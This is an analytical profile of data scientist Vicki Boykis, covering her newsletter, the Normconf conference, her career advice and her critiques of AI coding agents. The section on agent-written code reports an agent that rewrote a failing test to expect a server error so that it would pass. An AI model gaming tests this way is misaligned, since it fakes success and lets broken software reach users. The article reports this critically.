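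Boykis published often at first, sending out ten issues of her newsletter, Normcore Tech, in October 2019. The newsletter covered more than data science, and that autumn she wrote about Dropbox, Edward Snowden, journalists' salaries, Russia's internet and the robot hand that OpenAI had trained to solve a Rubik's Cube. It ran on Substack, which lets writers charge for subscriptions. In *Why subscribe?*, she offered one or two free posts a week and one more for people who paid $5 a month.

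In July 2021, Boykis stopped publishing her newsletter on a schedule. In *Scaling Normcore way down*, Boykis (2021) explained that she had a new position at work and had nearly exhausted her themes, such as "good things don't scale" and "boring technology is good". She was also tired of newsletters, including her own, that kept covering the same few companies. She decided to write when she had something to say, and sent only four issues in 2022.

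By December 2023, Boykis had moved her newsletter from Substack to Buttondown, a simpler service. In *Hello it's Normcore again*, Boykis (2023) called the old version a product of the years of near-zero interest rates and optimism about the "creator economy". She wanted to write in Markdown, a plain-text format that is easy to move between services, and eventually to keep all her writing on her own website. The newsletter now mostly carries posts from her blog. She sent ten issues between January and early November 2026, as many as in a single month of 2019.

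On her website, Boykis also lists two articles for *Increment*, a software engineering magazine, and two books for which she was technical editor, the person who checks that the explanations and code are correct. One is about SQL for data scientists and the other about recommendation systems.

### Normconf

In August 2022, Boykis's Twitter feed was full of miserable researchers waiting to hear whether NeurIPS had accepted their papers. In *Everything I learned about accidentally running a successful tech conference*, Boykis (2022) recalls wishing for an event about the things she did every day. She proposed one in a joke tweet, and people asked her to make it real. Ben Labaschin, Guenia Izquierdo, Jeremy Jordan and Roy Keyes volunteered to help, though none of the five had ever organized a conference.

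Normconf took place online on December 15, 2022. It was free and lasted 15 hours, so that people in most time zones could watch some of it live. Data7 (2022), a data science institute at the University of Arizona, advertised it with a description in which the organizers promised "mundane, behind-the-scenes, how-the-sausage-is-made" material. The organizers used Slack, Zoom, GitHub and YouTube because everyone already knew these tools. They spent most of their money on microphones, lights, a videographer and design.

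The organizers of NormConf expected at most 500 people but gave out more than 7,000 tickets. They also raised $15,000 in donations for NumFocus, a foundation that supports scientific software. More than 10,000 people tuned in over the day, but never more than about 740 at once. That makes at most 11,100 hours of viewing, or roughly an hour per person, so most of the audience must have watched only a talk or two. The praise that Boykis quotes comes from the conference's own Slack, where the most enthusiastic people were. One blogger wrote in *NormConf 2022 thoughts* that they didn't attend the whole conference and skipped much of the data engineering material because it had little to do with their job.

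Boykis called Normconf the highlight of her year and said she would never do it again. She thought people would expect the next one to be bigger, and she didn't want to spend a year finding sponsors and moderators.

### "Data science is different now"

Boykis wrote her best-known piece of career advice for the people who kept emailing her to ask how to get into data science. She thought too many beginners were applying. She estimated from screening résumés, interviewing and mentoring that a typical opening, especially a junior one, drew 100 or more applicants, up from about 20. A friend had gone through 500 résumés for a single job.

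Boykis warned readers that this was anecdotal. Applicant counts can also mislead because one person applies for many jobs. If 1,000 people each apply to 50 of the same 500 openings, the average opening gets 100 applicants, but there are only two people for every job.

She then tried to estimate the gap from published figures, but the figures don't support her argument. More than 100,000 people had started a free deep learning course from Fast.ai. Boykis assumed that 7% would finish, which gives 7,000 people for the 10,000 US vacancies that one study had found in AI and machine learning, leaving 3,000 unfilled. She added that more than ten bootcamps were each teaching 25 people every 12 weeks, but ten such bootcamps would produce only about 1,100 graduates a year, too few to fill the remaining jobs. University programs, other online courses and PhDs leaving academia might have made up the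 difference, but she had no totals for them. She also cited LinkedIn's estimate of a shortage of 151,717 people with data science skills.

The number of jobs also varied across her sources, from 10,000 to about 150,000, depending on the year and on who counted as a data scientist.

A glut of beginners can exist alongside a shortage of experienced data scientists, though. Boykis's claim was about beginners, and she pointed out that employers with formal requirements will always choose the experienced candidate. This version of the claim is plausible, but totals can't test it, so growth in the overall number of data science jobs since 2019 wouldn't refute it. Testing it would require knowing how many different people compete for each entry-level job and how that has changed, but the essay relies only on her impressions.

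Beginners expected to spend their time on machine learning, but Boykis told them that most of it would go into cleaning and moving data. She estimated the split in her own consulting work over the previous two years at 85% to 15%. She also ran a Twitter poll, which she called "extremely non-scientific", and quoted other engineers with the same complaint. Job titles added to the confusion. Lyft, she noted, hired people as data scientists to do what other companies called data analysis.

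So her first piece of advice was not to aim for a data science job. She suggested getting in through the "back door" as a junior developer, data analyst or something similar. She cited a report of about 50,000 job postings for data scientists, 125,000 for data analysts and 500,000 for data engineers. These numbers support her advice better than her other figures support her claim of a glut, but they don't show how many people were applying for the engineering jobs.

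She recommended learning three things, in order of difficulty:

1. SQL, because almost any company keeps data in a database that understands it.
2. One programming language, well enough to test, package and deploy a program. She preferred Python, while admitting that R was better for statistics.
3. One of the big cloud services, since more and more companies keep their data and models there.

All three are useful in ordinary software jobs, so a reader who never became a data scientist would not have wasted the effort. The plan is close to Boykis's own route from analyst to programmer, but people for whom that route failed are less likely to write career advice.

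### Keeping a context window

Four years later, experienced people felt lost as well. ChatGPT had been out for less than a year when Boykis gave a keynote at PyData Amsterdam on September 14, 2023. A friend with 15 years in machine learning had told her they no longer knew what to make of the field. (Boykis misdates the 2023 talk to 2024 in the transcript of her 2026 keynote.)

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In *Build and keep your context window*, Boykis (2023) applies the term to an engineer's knowledge of where tools and ideas came from. She argues that engineers without that knowledge rebuild things that already exist or throw out things that work because something new has more hype.

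One of her examples is from the programmer Ellen Ullman, who spent a day in the 1990s removing Windows from her computer so that she could install Linux. In the middle of the night the empty machine displayed "no ROM basic, system halted." The first IBM personal computers had the programming language BASIC built into a chip. Manufacturers had long since dropped the chip, but nobody had removed the message. Someone who knows this history can tell that the message only means the computer has no operating system.

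Boykis begins her explanation of LLMs with the Markov chain, an old statistical method. The simplest kind predicts the next word from the current one alone. If "machine" came before "learning" in seven headlines out of ten and before "code" in the other three, the program follows "machine" with "learning" 70% of the time. She had used this method in 2015 to generate fake Hacker News headlines, which weren't very good. Later methods such as n-grams and Word2Vec take in several words, and the attention mechanism in modern models weighs all the text in the window. She notes that LLMs are not Markov chains, but argues that ChatGPT follows a long history of predicting text from context.

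This approach is good for calming panic, but it explains where the method came from better than what it can do. Someone who fully understood Markov chains in 2015 had no reason to expect that a distant successor would write working software. The comparisons can also hide important differences. In the 2026 keynote, Boykis said that attention "is really a cache, which is really a hash map." But a hash map returns the value stored under one exact key, while attention compares a query with many keys and returns a weighted average of their values. If two keys hold the values 10 and 20 and get weights of 0.7 and 0.3, attention returns 13, which is not stored under either key.

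In 2024 she gave a keynote at PyCon Italia, a conference for Python programmers. Boykis (2024) argued in *Stay Close to the Metal* that developers owe much of their productivity to tools that hide underlying details, such as the cloud and LLMs, but that these abstractions also keep them from thinking clearly about their problems.

### Code written by agents

By April 2026 Boykis was applying this argument to coding agents. *Mechanical sympathy* (Boykis, 2026) takes its title from motor racing, where the phrase refers to a driver's feel for the car. In software it means writing code that suits the system it runs on. She thinks agents lack a good engineer's sense of the limits of their code and product. As evidence, she lists things that had happened to her in the previous few weeks with tools from several companies.

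The worst case came when Boykis asked the agent to fix a failing test. The test expected a web server to return 200, the code for a successful request, but got 500, the code for a server failure. The agent first tried to change the program instead of the test. On its second try, it rewrote the test to expect 500, so the test would pass whenever the server failed.

In another case, an agent kept trying to get a test to pass when it should have suggested making the code simpler and easier to test. Agents also used type names that Python's developers had deprecated years earlier, even when she gave them a specification, and they left out uv, a newer tool for managing Python projects. She linked to other people's work in which agents "fixed" code that was already correct, or produced worse code with each round of revision.

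Some of these problems are more serious than others. A test that approves a server failure can let a broken product reach users, whereas the old type names still work and plenty of good programmers don't use uv. Boykis doesn't record how often the agents got things right, so her list doesn't show how common the mistakes are. She admits that a new model could make her examples obsolete by the time she publishes, "or three microseconds from now". This is more likely because she usually waits a couple of months before trying a new AI product. In June 2026 Boykis reported that models small enough to run on her 2022 laptop had become "surprisingly good".

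She says her larger point is that hundreds of small misjudgments add up to make software hard to use and change, even if none matters much alone. That could remain true even if every example on her list no longer applies. Her claim that people can learn mechanical sympathy but coding agents can't is weaker, and in the next sentence she allows that agents may someday learn it.

#### The NASA analogy

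On April 17, Boykis gave the keynote *Build yourself flowers* at the Applied Machine Learning Conference in Charlottesville, Virginia. She asked whether it is still worth doing machine learning well when LLMs can produce code so quickly. She drew part of her answer from a 2012 NASA report on engineering excellence, which Boykis (2026) had discussed on her blog earlier that month.

The report lists five root causes of failures at NASA, and Boykis was most interested in the first. NASA's early engineers designed, built and tested a system themselves before they paid a contractor to produce it. Later the agency moved toward supervising other people's engineering. Its staff did less independent testing and lost the practical experience that had helped them catch a contractor's mistakes. Boykis thinks engineers risk losing the same experience if they hand their work over entirely to AI.

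The analogy works best for an engineer who approves code they couldn't have written. The situation with agents is worse in one way, because NASA's contractors employed engineers who understood what they were building, while nobody may understand a program written by an agent. But software is much easier to test than a rocket, and a team can often undo a bad release within minutes. Agents can also write tests and review code, so a company might get some of its independent checking from them, provided they don't all make the same mistakes.

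#### Where AI helped with Rijksearch

Boykis let a model write some of Rijksearch, her search engine for paintings, directly in Go, which was new to her. She couldn't understand the code or reproduce it once she got up from the computer, and she couldn't tell whether it was correct. An experienced Go developer reviewed it and found a lot that didn't follow the language's conventions.

After that she learned Go from printed books and online examples, and used LLMs to answer questions she would otherwise have kept asking a senior colleague. This worked much better. She also used models to help her understand the museum's unfamiliar data service and write scripts for analyzing the records. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generated part of the front end. She liked how it looked but wasn't sure the code was solid enough for production.

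Boykis says AI was mostly no help with architecture. She already knew she needed two towers, that searches had to be fast and that indexing could be slow, and she had learned about Redis vector sets by following the field. But this doesn't show that a model would have given her bad advice, because she seems to have had the answers before she needed to ask. The Go episode is better evidence for her argument because she tried both ways of working and could compare them.

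#### Losing control of the code

In May 2026 Boykis wrote that she felt she was losing control of her code when she worked with agents. The problem apparently extended beyond Go, a language she was still learning.

In *Bad code is kudzu*, Boykis (2026) compares app features to an invasive vine because they are hard to remove once other people build on them. If agents make features quicker to add but no easier to remove, a product could fill up with such code faster. But Boykis's evidence about agents is mostly her own experience, which can't show how common these problems are or whether the time agents save makes up for them.

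In the keynote she also gave a reason for doing the work well that doesn't depend on productivity, which is that striving for mastery is part of being human. Mastery takes time, and she reckons that Rijksearch took her about a month to build and ten years of practice. In a blog post that March, she had advised engineers in a slump to do some things inefficiently on purpose, such as building something from scratch, reading a programming book on paper or working through a problem on the back of an envelope.
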